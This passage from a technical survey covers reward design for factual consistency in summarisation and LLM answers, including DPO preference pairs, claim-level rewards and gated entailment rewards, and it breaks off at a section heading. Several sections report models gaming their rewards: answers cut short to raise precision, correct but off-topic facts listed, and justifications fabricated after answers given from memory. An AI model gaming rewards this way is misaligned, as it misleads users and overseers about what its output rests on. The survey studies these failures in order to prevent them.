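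They countered it by multiplying each log-probability in the loss by $1 - |1 - \ell/\ell^*|$, where $\ell$ is the candidate's length and $\ell^*$ the reference's. A candidate as long as the reference keeps its full weight in training, one that is 50% longer gets half, and one that is twice as long gets none. On SAMSum's test set, this cut the average length from 30.0 to 20.6 and lowered entailment by only two points.

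### CONSEQ and question answering

Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, built their checker, QUALS, from a model that writes questions together with their answers. It generates question-answer pairs from the summary, then compares how probable each pair is given the article and given the summary:

$$\text{QUALS} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(LL_{\text{doc}}(q_i, a_i) - LL_{\text{summ}}(q_i, a_i)\big).$$

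$LL$ is the average log-likelihood per token. In one of the paper's examples, a summary gives an AirAsia plane the flight number 4U 9525, which belonged to a different crash and isn't in the article. The question-answer pair about the flight number scores −2.615 and the pair about the airline scores −0.054, so the summary's QUALS, the average of the two, is about −1.33.

CONSEQ trains with references as good examples and the model's own samples as bad ones. For XSum, it takes the 30% of references with the highest QUALS. It also samples six summaries per article, keeps the worst of each six, and takes the lowest-scoring 30% of those. It then keeps only the articles that appear in both groups, 6,492 out of 203,540. The loss is $-\log p(s)$ for a good summary and $-\log(1 - p(s))$ for a bad one. If $p(s)$ is the probability of the whole summary, the second term has almost no effect, since a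 summary with a probability of one in a million adds only a millionth to the loss. The code presumably applies this term word by word, because removing it lowered the score from QAGS, a slower question-answering checker, from 34.4 to 31.9.

On XSum, CONSEQ raised the QAGS score from 29.8 with likelihood training alone to 34.4, while ROUGE-1 fell by 0.5. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAGS rose from 82.8 to 84.8 and ROUGE-1 barely changed. Annotators also compared 100 pairs of summaries from each dataset. They judged CONSEQ's summary more consistent in 18 pairs and less consistent in 9 on XSum, and more consistent in 18 and less consistent in 7 on CNN/Daily Mail. If the two methods were equally good, splits at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time for XSum and 4% for CNN/Daily Mail.

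### Stability, cost and copying compared with reinforcement learning

There is little evidence that these methods are more stable than reinforcement learning. Nan and colleagues also tried a policy gradient with QUALS as the reward, and the summaries became unintelligible after a few hundred updates. But they describe no likelihood term or KL penalty in that run, and Paulus and colleagues had already shown that training on a reward without a likelihood term makes summaries less readable. Chern and colleagues left the comparison with reinforcement learning to future work.

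Offline methods need less computation than reinforcement learning because they score their candidates once, rather than scoring new samples throughout training. Even that can take too long with a slow checker. Nan and colleagues estimated that scoring six candidates for every CNN/Daily Mail training article would take 584 days on one GPU with QAGS, while QUALS took 66 hours on four GPUs. But offline candidates come from an earlier version of the model, whose mistakes may no longer be typical. CONSEQ's online version draws fresh samples but reached only 32.3 on QAGS, although it had to choose its examples from very small batches.

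Copying is the hardest to compare. With similar checkers on XSum, Roit and colleagues' strongest setting raised the entailment rate by 31 points and the share of copied words by 6 points. Zablotskaia and colleagues' strongest setting raised the entailment rate by 28 points and the share of copied words by 10. Zablotskaia and colleagues used a much smaller summariser, so the extra copying may be unrelated to the ranking loss.

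In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted the training data for a headline-writing task by how much each reference copies from its source, then trained a separate BART model on each quarter without using a factuality score. Human judges rated outputs faithful 71.8% of the time for the model trained on the least copied quarter and 89.2% of the time for the model trained on the most copied. These four models give a baseline for the faithfulness that copying alone achieves.

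Two factuality methods did no better than that baseline. Loss truncation, which drops the training examples with the highest loss, reached 87.2%, and training only on the tokens that DAE accepts reached 86.3%. Both improved on the 83.3% from ordinary training, but they also copied more. At the same levels of copying, a straight line between the two most extractive baseline models gives about 87.8% and 87.5%. A selector did beat the baseline, by choosing the least copied of four candidates that a fine-tuned checker accepted. No such baseline exists for the ranking methods on XSum, so it is unclear how much of their improvement comes from copying.

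### Preference pairs for direct preference optimisation

Recent work mostly replaces the contrastive loss with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred text $y_+$ and a rejected text $y_-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

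where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The comparison with the anchor model takes the place of a separate likelihood term. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If $y_+$ becomes twice as probable as under the anchor and $y_-$ half as probable, the bracket is $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the loss falls only to 0.66. Unlike the contrastive loss, it never reaches zero.

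The main difficulty is choosing the preference pairs. Removing false statements makes a text shorter, so the preferred text is often the shorter one. A model trained on such pairs with DPO learns to write very short answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore accepts a pair only if the two lengths differ by at most 10% and factual precision differs by more than 0.1.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, build this concern into the score itself. Their system, VERI-DPO, summarises hospital stays. A checker labels each claim in a candidate as supported ($n_A$ claims), contradicted ($n_B$) or not addressed by the patient's records ($n_C$). Apart from penalties for repetition and boilerplate, the score is

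$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12),$$

with $n$ the total number of claims. A summary with nine supported claims and one unaddressed claim scores 9 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 11. One with four claims, all supported, scores only 5, although its precision is perfect. A pair qualifies if the scores differ by at least 2 and the claim counts by at most 6, with further limits on contradictions in the preferred text.

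After an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 1,513 pairs, the share of contradicted claims in its summaries fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the checker used to build the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The summaries also grew longer. Two researchers, who didn't know which model had written each summary, preferred the trained model's for faithfulness in 56 of 100 judgements and the original model's in 18. But on 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, the share of contradicted claims according to GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

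Training on the preferred summaries alone left the share of claims that GPT-4o marked as contradicted at 10.0%, so most of the gain came from comparing preferred summaries with rejected ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the controls on coverage and repetition, the checker's scores differed more within pairs, but the trained model did worse. GPT-4o marked 8.6% of the model's claims as contradicted, compared with 7.4% for matched runs with the controls, and the model's summaries contained about five times as much repetition.

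Training seems to work best on pairs of summaries that differ in little except their facts. Ye and colleagues raised BART's AlignScore on XSum to 86.6 by pairing the two most probable summaries from beam search, but only to 72.0 by pairing a beam-search summary with a random sample. An earlier method, which always prefers the more probable beam-search summary without using a factuality checker, reached 62.0 on the similar pairs, almost the same as BART's starting score.

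*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) creates similar pairs by having a language model plant errors in the reference. The model replaces names with false ones and adds unsupported material, and the result serves as the rejected text. Compared with likelihood training, DPO on these pairs raised the faithfulness score from 0.73 to 0.77 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 0.84 to 0.86 for one with 1.5 billion. It made no difference at 3 billion (0.93) or 7 billion (0.96). Scores that high leave little room for improvement, but larger models may also seldom make mistakes like swapped names. VERI-DPO's rejected summaries, by contrast, contained errors that its 8-billion-parameter model had made itself.

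## Answers and running summaries by large language models, checked claim by claim

A chatbot's answer can contain dozens of statements. If the source supports 49 of 50, a strict check of the full answer fails it, just as it fails an answer that is wrong throughout. Many recent systems therefore split the output into single claims, check each one and combine the verdicts into a reward.

Suppose an answer says that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics. A language model splits this into three claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won two Nobel Prizes in physics. For each claim, the software finds relevant passages, either in documents it has already retrieved or through a new search, and a checker decides whether they support it. The first two claims pass, but the third fails because one of the prizes was in chemistry, so the share of supported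 claims is 2/3.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* checks answers with VeriScore, a program that looks for evidence with Google searches. The original program took about two minutes per answer. Running its steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds, fast enough to score new samples throughout training.

### Why precision needs a coverage term

Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. Precision is $F/T$. If the model adds a claim that has a probability $q$ of being supported, expected precision rises only when

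$$\frac{F+q}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{F}{T}.$$

When precision is 0.9, adding a claim that is 85% likely to be right lowers the expected score. The safest answer is therefore a single high-confidence claim. The same incentive to say less shortened summaries under Roit and colleagues' entailment reward.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds a term for the number of supported claims and another for relevance:

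$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}].$$

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, instead add up the verdicts and subtract a fixed penalty $\epsilon$ for every claim. Their reward is $\sum_k (z_k - \epsilon)$, where $z_k$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and they set $\epsilon$ to 0.6. The table compares three answers, using $\lambda = 0.1$ for illustration and leaving out the relevance term.

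| Answer | Precision | With the log term | With a cost of 0.6 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, 1 correct | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 10 claims, 9 correct | 0.90 | 1.05 | 3.0 |
| 50 claims, 40 correct | 0.80 | 1.16 | 10.0 |

Both coverage terms reverse the ranking, but the answer that now scores highest contains ten false statements, while the one-claim answer contains none. The logarithm limits this effect because each further correct claim adds less to the score. Liu and Wang's sum has no such limit, so adding any claim with more than a 60% chance of being correct raises the expected score. If $\epsilon$ were close to zero, adding almost any claim would raise it, just as adding almost any sentence raised the score under Pasunuru and Bansal's length ratio. At $\epsilon = 1$, a correct claim adds nothing and a wrong one subtracts 1, so saying nothing scores as well as a perfect answer.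 Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model more conservative and lowered recall.

A model can also list correct claims about the wrong subject. In an early run in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent this. Liu and Wang give a reward of −1 to any output that fails a relevance check.

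With all three reward terms, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* raised precision by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and the answers contained 23% more correct claims. Liu and Wang's 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.4% accuracy on one benchmark, FactBench, compared with 77.1% for the earlier method. Little of that lead comes from the claim reward, since accuracy was already 82.5% before the final reward stage, after the model had learned to attach realistic confidence estimates to its claims.

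In *StepGap* (2026), a plain penalty on contradictions alone reduced them, but the model's claims became vaguer and harder to check.

### A weighted sum of recall, precision and general quality

Counting correct claims gives a trivial fact the same weight as an essential one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each training question a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. To build it, they sample eight answers from the untrained model, split them into claims, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the most important supported ones, about 11 per question.

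During training, a verifier marks every item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With $C$, $D$ and $M$ for the three counts, the first two rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+D+M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

A third reward covers claims that are not on the checklist. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim in the answer is true, without looking anything up, and $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the average. For the 14-billion-parameter system this model was right 83% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. The full reward is

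$$R = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $\kappa + \gamma + \mu = 1$. $R_{\text{general}}$ comes from a small model of human preferences and is meant to protect readability. The last two terms are penalties for very long or badly formatted outputs.

Suppose an answer states six of 11 checklist facts correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Recall is 0.55 and precision is 0.86. With Li and colleagues' preferred weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and if the other terms stay the same, removing the contradicted fact would add 0.036 to the reward, and correctly stating one of the omitted facts would add 0.027. The incentives to remove errors and to add missing facts are therefore about equal.

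The table shows the results of varying the weights for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Recall and precision come from the LongWiki benchmark, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on the LongFact benchmark.

| Weights for recall, precision, truth | Recall | Precision | Preferred |
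|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Training on truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall. Training on the checklist alone slightly lowered precision, yet the judge, GPT-4.1, chose those answers 95% of the time. It was instructed to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness, and evidently gave comprehensiveness a lot of weight. Li and colleagues appear to have picked their preferred weights using these same benchmark results, so the gains for that setting may be slightly inflated.

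The model answers without a source text, so this method measures whether its claims are true rather than whether they are consistent with a source. The method can't teach the model new facts, because the checklist contains only claims the model produced before this training in at least one of eight attempts. Training needs no searches, and computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, an earlier claim-checking method that retrieves evidence each time.

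### Correct answers with fabricated reasons

In medicine, a user may need to check the reasons for an answer as well as the answer itself. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, write an evidence summary with a citation for each claim, and then answer. They measured the fabrication rate, the share of claims that have no citation or don't follow from the passages they cite.

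When Chen and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but its fabrication rate rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and write a justification afterwards.

One test question concerns a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The model retrieves one guideline and correctly recommends metformin and empagliflozin. It then states, without a citation, that drugs of empagliflozin's type cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The reduction in that trial was 14% for those events and 38% for cardiovascular deaths. A reward based only on the final answer gives this output the maximum score despite the error.

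*GRACE* (2026) found a similar effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that answered questions about a given text. Rewarding correct answers lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding a reward for faithful steps reversed the decline.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a gate, which pays for a correct answer only if every claim passes an entailment check:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\, r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{concise}}.$$

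Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and $r_{\text{concise}}$ is a penalty that grows from 0 to −1 as the model uses up its limit of eight searches. To compute $r_{\text{faith}}$, an entailment model takes each passage that a claim cites as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The claim's support $f_i$ is the highest entailment probability among those passages, or 0 if it cites none. Then

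$$r_{\text{faith}} = \begin{cases} \text{the average of all } f_i & \text{if every } f_i > 0.7 \\ -0.5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search penalty is meant to discourage a model from gathering many passages and citing them all for every claim. Because only the best passage counts, just one of them would need to pass.

### The gate compared with a weighted sum

*CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the usual way to combine rewards for citations and correctness, and *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses one with an entailment-based reward. A sum lets a good score on one term make up for a bad score on another.

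Suppose a model makes two relevant searches and writes an output with three claims, so $r_{\text{valid}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{concise}} = -0.25$. A supported claim has $f = 0.9$ and a fabricated one has $f = 0.1$. The table gives the total reward under three rules. The first averages support over the claims, the second uses Chen and colleagues' $r_{\text{faith}}$ without the gate, and the third is their full reward.

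| Answer | Reasons | Average support | Penalty, no gate | Penalty and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | All supported | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Correct | One fabricated | 1.49 | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| Wrong | All supported | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Wrong | One fabricated | 0.49 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The fabricated claim lowers the score by only 0.13 with plain averaging and by 0.70 with the penalty. Even with the penalty, a correct answer with a fabricated reason scores higher than a wrong answer without fabrication, but the gate reverses that order.

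The order affects what GRPO reinforces. If a group contains only correct answers with fabricated reasons and wrong answers with supported reasons, the ungated reward makes the fabrications more probable, while the gated reward makes them less so. If every answer is correct and the rewards take only the two values in the table, the gate makes no difference, because gaps of 0.70 and 1.70 produce identical advantages. The gate should therefore have most of its effect on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

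The results fit this analysis. "Evidence F1" in the next table compares the model's claims with those that three physicians thought a good summary should contain.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.6 | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6 | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Entailment term without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8% | 74.2 |
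| Entailment term with the gate | 75.1 | 4.7% | 82.6 |

A run that kept the two search terms but had no entailment signal had a fabrication rate of 28.5%. The weighted sum therefore lowered the rate by about 16 points and the gate by another 8, without reducing accuracy. The gate doesn't work well by itself. When Chen and colleagues kept it but lowered the weight on $r_{\text{faith}}$ from 0.5 to 0.1, evidence F1 was only 65.3, about the same as before reward training. Raising the weight to 1.0 increased evidence F1 to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1.

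GPT-5.5 judged the fabrication rates, so the improvement doesn't depend on the entailment model used in training. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and found 29.9% unsupported for the model rewarded only for correct answers and 5.2% for the gated one. Oddly, these rates closely match the overall ones, even though Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, which should have made them much higher. The gap between the models is still much too large to be chance.

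The 31.8% rate includes true statements without a citation, so "fabricated" is a strong word for it. Across the models tested, between 72% and 98% of claims had a citation, so missing citations could explain most of the 31.8% or very little of it.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the gated model uses the passages it retrieves. When Chen and colleagues replaced those passages with ones for unrelated questions, the gated model's accuracy fell by 16.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. This reliance is a drawback when the search fails, since with the unrelated passages the gated model was right only 58.5% of the time and the other model 69.4%.

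The gated model showed no sign of gaming the entailment reward in the usual ways, by making vaguer claims or copying the evidence. It named slightly more medical entities per sentence than the model rewarded only for correct answers (2.3 versus 2.1), and its word overlap with the evidence rose only slightly, from 0.31 after fine-tuning to 0.34.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the opposite gate, which rewards grounding only when the answer is right. The reward is $F_1 + F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1) \cdot (\text{grounding} + \dots)$, where $F_1$ measures the answer's correctness. A well-grounded wrong answer with $F_1 = 0$ gets no reward. A correct answer still gets 1 with no grounding, compared with 1.73 for a grounding score of 1, so this reward protects accuracy but leaves room for fabricated reasons. *LazyMem* (2026) uses a softer gate for an agent's stored notes, giving completely unfaithful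 content zero reward and otherwise adding the scores for faithfulness and usefulness.

### Running summaries

Each update to a running summary starts from the previous summary rather than the full source, so the model can't recover a fact that has dropped out, and an invented fact can persist. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to read research papers in pieces of about 500 tokens, rewriting a summary of at most 500 tokens after each piece. A second model then answered five multiple-choice questions using only the final summary.

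A reward based on those answers arrives after 20 or more updates, too late to show which update lost the fact. Jeong and colleagues therefore score every update with a critic, a language model trained beforehand on good, vague and deliberately falsified summaries. Let $z$ be the new summary, $h$ the previous summary together with the new text, and $Y$ the target answers. With $q$ for the critic's probabilities, the two scores are

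$$r_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \log \frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y \mid \text{no summary})}, \qquad r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{|z|} \log \frac{q(z \mid h)}{q(z \mid \text{no context})}.$$

The first score is high if the summary helps to predict the answers. The second is high if the text makes the summary's words more probable. If the critic gives "14%" a probability of 0.60 with the text and 0.05 without it, that token contributes $\log 12 \approx 2.5$ before averaging. An unsupported "38%", whose probability is 0.02 with the text and 0.05 without it, contributes −0.9. The second score serves as an entailment reward, but it is computed token by token. Jeong and colleagues use claim-level entailment only to evaluate the results.

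They rescale each score to between −0.5 and 0.5, then weight prediction by 0.30 and consistency by 0.11. They also multiply these rewards by 0.1, which makes each one small next to a task reward of up to 1. However, the critic's rewards occur at every update, while the task reward loses 10% of its value for each step back in time. Over 20 updates, the critic's rewards can add up to 0.18 for the first summary, compared with at most 0.14 from the task. For the last summary, the limits are 0.02 from the critic and 1 from the task. The critic therefore has most influence on early updates. Its weight falls to zero partway through training, leaving only the task reward and a small formatting penalty.

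The table gives results for 338 papers and 500 chats. In the chats, the model keeps a running description of the user's goals and preferences. For the papers, the second model can abstain, and each wrong answer subtracts a third of a point from the score.

| Rewards | Paper score | Papers: claims supported | Papers: supported claims per summary | Chats: claims contradicted | Chats: supported claims per summary |
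|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 98.0% | 33.0 | 11.0% | 18.7 |
| Task | 54.4 | 98.4% | 47.3 | 7.0% | 23.1 |
| Task and prediction | 51.5 | 98.4% | 49.9 | 6.5% | 22.0 |
| Task, prediction and consistency | 66.4 | 97.5% | 54.0 | 4.3% | 40.3 |

On the papers, nearly all claims were supported even without training, so the full reward mainly helped the model keep more of the right information. On the chats, the share of contradicted claims fell from 7.0% with the task reward to 4.3% with the full reward because the model added correct claims. Dividing the number of supported claims by the share supported gives about 26 claims per summary with the task reward and 44 with the full reward, so the number of contradicted claims per summary was roughly 1.9 in both cases.

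The paper score also depends heavily on when the critic's weight falls. If the weight never falls, the score is 57.1, only 2.7 points above the task reward alone. An earlier and a later schedule both gave about 61. The published margins of error cover variation between papers but not between training runs, so part of the best schedule's advantage may be due to chance.

### What remains of the likelihood loss

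None of these systems keeps a likelihood loss during reward training. Those that use likelihood training do it first, on outputs from other models or from the model itself, because open-ended questions usually have no human-written reference to imitate.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 38,000 search sessions planned by GPT-4o and carried out by a larger Qwen model. They kept only sessions with a correct answer and an average entailment score above 0.65, and excluded the retrieved text from the loss so that the model would not memorise it. During reward training, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 kept the model close to this fine-tuned version. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also used a KL penalty, and fine-tuned on the most precise of ten answers the starting model gave to each question. Liu and Wang also began with fine-tuning, then ran GRPO, DPO and a second round of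 GRPO.

Li and colleagues use neither initial fine-tuning nor a KL penalty in their main runs, and rely on the general-quality reward to keep the text readable. They attribute good results to this choice, but the evidence is mixed. Compared with runs that started from a fine-tuned model, the main runs had a higher F1 of precision and recall on LongFact (0.733 against 0.692) but a lower one on LongWiki (0.568 against 0.651). When they applied the method to a model that already followed instructions, they replaced the general-quality reward with a KL penalty.

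In MaxIM, the summariser has a KL penalty but no fine-tuning stage of its own. Jeong and colleagues use the likelihood loss to train the critic, then use the critic's log-probabilities as the reward.

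## What the weights do to fluency and factual consistency

The table shows how the main systems weighted their rewards. The anchor is the term that keeps the text readable by holding the model close either to the human references (the likelihood loss) or to an earlier model (a KL penalty).

| System | Reward weights | Anchor and weight | Other weights tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, news | ROUGE 0.9984 | Likelihood, 0.0016 | Reward only, likelihood only |
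| Pasunuru and Bansal, news | ROUGE 0.9985, ROUGESal 0.9995, entailment 0.9999 | Likelihood, the remainder | Tuned for each reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, radiology summaries | ROUGE 0.97, correctness 0.97 | Likelihood, 0.03 | Tuned on held-out reports |
| Miura and colleagues, X-ray reports | BERTScore 0.495, entities 0.495 | Likelihood, 0.01 | Likelihood from 0.001 to 0.03, results unpublished |
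| Delbrouck and colleagues, X-ray reports | BERTScore 0.495, RadGraph 0.495 | Likelihood, 0.01 | Same weights as Miura and colleagues |
| Roit and colleagues, news | Entailment 0.9 or 0.8 | KL penalty, 0.1 or 0.2 | KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Gundersen and colleagues, X-ray reports | A single reward | KL penalty, 0.01 | Only the reward varied |
| Li and colleagues, open questions | Recall 1/4, precision 1/4, truthfulness 1/2, general quality 0.1 | Neither | Four other splits of the first three |
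| Chen and colleagues, medical answers | Correct answer 1, entailment 0.5, searches 0.2 and 0.1 | KL penalty, 0.001 | Entailment 0.1 and 1.0 |

Most of the teams that used a likelihood anchor tuned their weights, so we know the chosen weights worked but very little about how much the choice mattered. The weights are also less comparable across systems than they look. Judging by the gradients, the likelihood loss has more influence in five of the systems than its small weight suggests, and the three KL penalties differ less in strength than their weights, which are up to a factor of 200 apart.

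### The printed weight and the effective weight

For a self-critical loss with a likelihood anchor, one training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\lambda_{\text{RL}}\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\sum_t \nabla \log p(y^s_t) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{NLL}}\sum_t \nabla \log p(y^*_t),$$

where $y^s$ is the sampled output, $\hat{y}$ the greedy one and $y^*$ the reference. The likelihood gradient enters at full size. The reward gradient is first multiplied by the gap between two scores, which is usually small.

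If the reward has weight 0.99, the likelihood loss has weight 0.01, and the sampled output scores 0.02 higher than the greedy one, then the log-probability gradient is scaled by 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 for each sampled word and by 0.01 for each reference word. The ratio is about 2 to 1, although the ratio of the weights is 99 to 1.

This is only an illustration. It assumes that the code sums both losses over words in the same way, that the two texts are about equally long, and that the gradient of a word's log-probability is about the same size in both. The third assumption is the weakest. The gradient for a word with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$, at least for that word's own raw score, and a model usually assigns higher probability to its own words than to a human's. If sampled words have a typical probability of 0.8 and reference words 0.4, the reward term's push becomes 0.0198 ×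 0.2 ≈ 0.004 and the likelihood term's becomes 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so the likelihood term is now the stronger one.

Systems can be compared by $\lambda_{\text{NLL}}/\lambda_{\text{RL}}$, the gap at which the two pushes are equal. For a system with two equally weighted rewards, this is the sum of their gaps. The ratio is 0.0016 for Paulus and colleagues, 0.0001 for Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward, 0.02 for Miura and colleagues and 0.03 for Zhang and colleagues. The likelihood term was therefore about 19 times as strong in Zhang and colleagues' radiology summaries as in Paulus and colleagues' news summaries. Yet radiologists found the reward-trained summaries less fluent than the baseline's, while crowd workers rated Paulus and colleagues' mixed model slightly more readable than its baseline. The tasks and raters differ, so the comparison is loose, but a strong likelihood term evidently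 doesn't guarantee fluency.

The balance between the likelihood and reward terms also shifts during training. The model starts from likelihood training, so at first the likelihood gradients from different examples nearly cancel. As the reward moves the model away from that starting point, they cancel less, and the likelihood term pulls the model back more strongly. The model's output distribution also often narrows during training, so samples become more like the greedy text and the reward gap between them shrinks.

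GRPO changes the scale again by dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation $\sigma$, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect. The KL penalty in the loss isn't divided by $\sigma$, so a KL weight of $\beta$ acts like $\beta\sigma$ relative to the raw reward. With $\beta = 0.01$, this is 0.002 when $\sigma$ is 0.2 and 0.0002 when $\sigma$ is 0.02. Roit and colleagues' weight of 0.1 multiplies a penalty weighed against an unnormalised log-probability, so it can't be compared with Gundersen and colleagues' 0.01 or Chen and colleagues' 0.001.

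With several rewards, their relative influence also depends on whether the program normalises them before or after adding them. Suppose entailment and ROUGE have equal weights, but within a group entailment has a standard deviation of 0.30 and ROUGE 0.03. If the program adds the rewards and then normalises the sum, entailment has ten times the influence. If it normalises each reward first, as Huang and colleagues did for X-ray reports, the two have equal influence. A weight $w$ then acts like $w/\sigma$ on the raw reward, where $\sigma$ is that reward's standard deviation within the group and changes from one source to the next. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, point out that such training need not follow any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

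They also tested normalising each reward separately, which improved the available trade-offs for all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, for two of four on maths problems with formatting instructions, and for neither of two on a rewriting task that used ROUGE as one reward. They attribute the maths results to normalisation giving extra weight to small differences in rewards that hardly vary. The same could happen with an entailment reward when every sampled summary is already well supported.

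### A smaller γ with a question-answering reward

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used the mixed loss of Paulus and colleagues with a different reward. A program hides each named entity in the article in turn, which turns the sentence into a question, and a question-answering model tries to recover the entity from the summary alone. One score measures how well its answers overlap with the right ones (QA F1), and another is the probability it gives to the right answer (QA confidence). The full reward is

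$$r = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\,\text{QA confidence} + 0.64\,\text{QA F1}.$$

The coefficients come from a regression that predicts human ratings of readability and relevance that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Three English speakers then rated new summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
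| ROUGE reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal coefficients | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted coefficients | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human references | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

For the question-answering rewards, Scialom and colleagues tried $\gamma = 0.9984$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and 0.5 worked better. The likelihood loss has a weight of $1-\gamma$ in their formula, so this change raised its weight from 0.0016 to 0.5. They concluded that a sensible reward removes the need for the likelihood loss to keep summaries readable, but the result fits the opposite conclusion at least as well, that these rewards also needed a strong likelihood term.

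The effective weights of likelihood and reward depend on the scale of the reward as well as on $\gamma$, so a value of $\gamma$ means little by itself. Suppose a sampled summary scores 0.02 higher than the greedy one on all three measures. The fitted coefficients add up to 3.77, so the reward gap is 0.075, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the likelihood push is about 13 times as strong as the reward push. With ROUGE alone and $\gamma = 0.9984$, the reward push is about 12 times as strong as the likelihood push. If scores in the code are in percentage points, every gap is 100 times larger and the reward push is stronger in both cases.

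A mixing weight that works for one network doesn't necessarily work for another. The ROUGE run probably used 0.9984, the value Paulus and colleagues had chosen. Its readability score was only 2.14, while their mixed model scored 7.04. Scialom and colleagues report that the ROUGE run's summaries often began well but became meaningless as they went on.

The most informative comparison is between the two sets of coefficients, because $\gamma$ is the same for both. With equal coefficients, ROUGE has 33% of the total instead of 23%, and readability is one point lower, with no significant difference in relevance. A relatively weaker likelihood term can't easily explain the drop, since equal coefficients make the total reward smaller. The balance among the rewards therefore affected readability even with the likelihood weight fixed. Nobody rated the summaries for factual consistency, so the experiment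 doesn't show how the same change affected false statements.

### Likelihood and KL anchors pull in different directions

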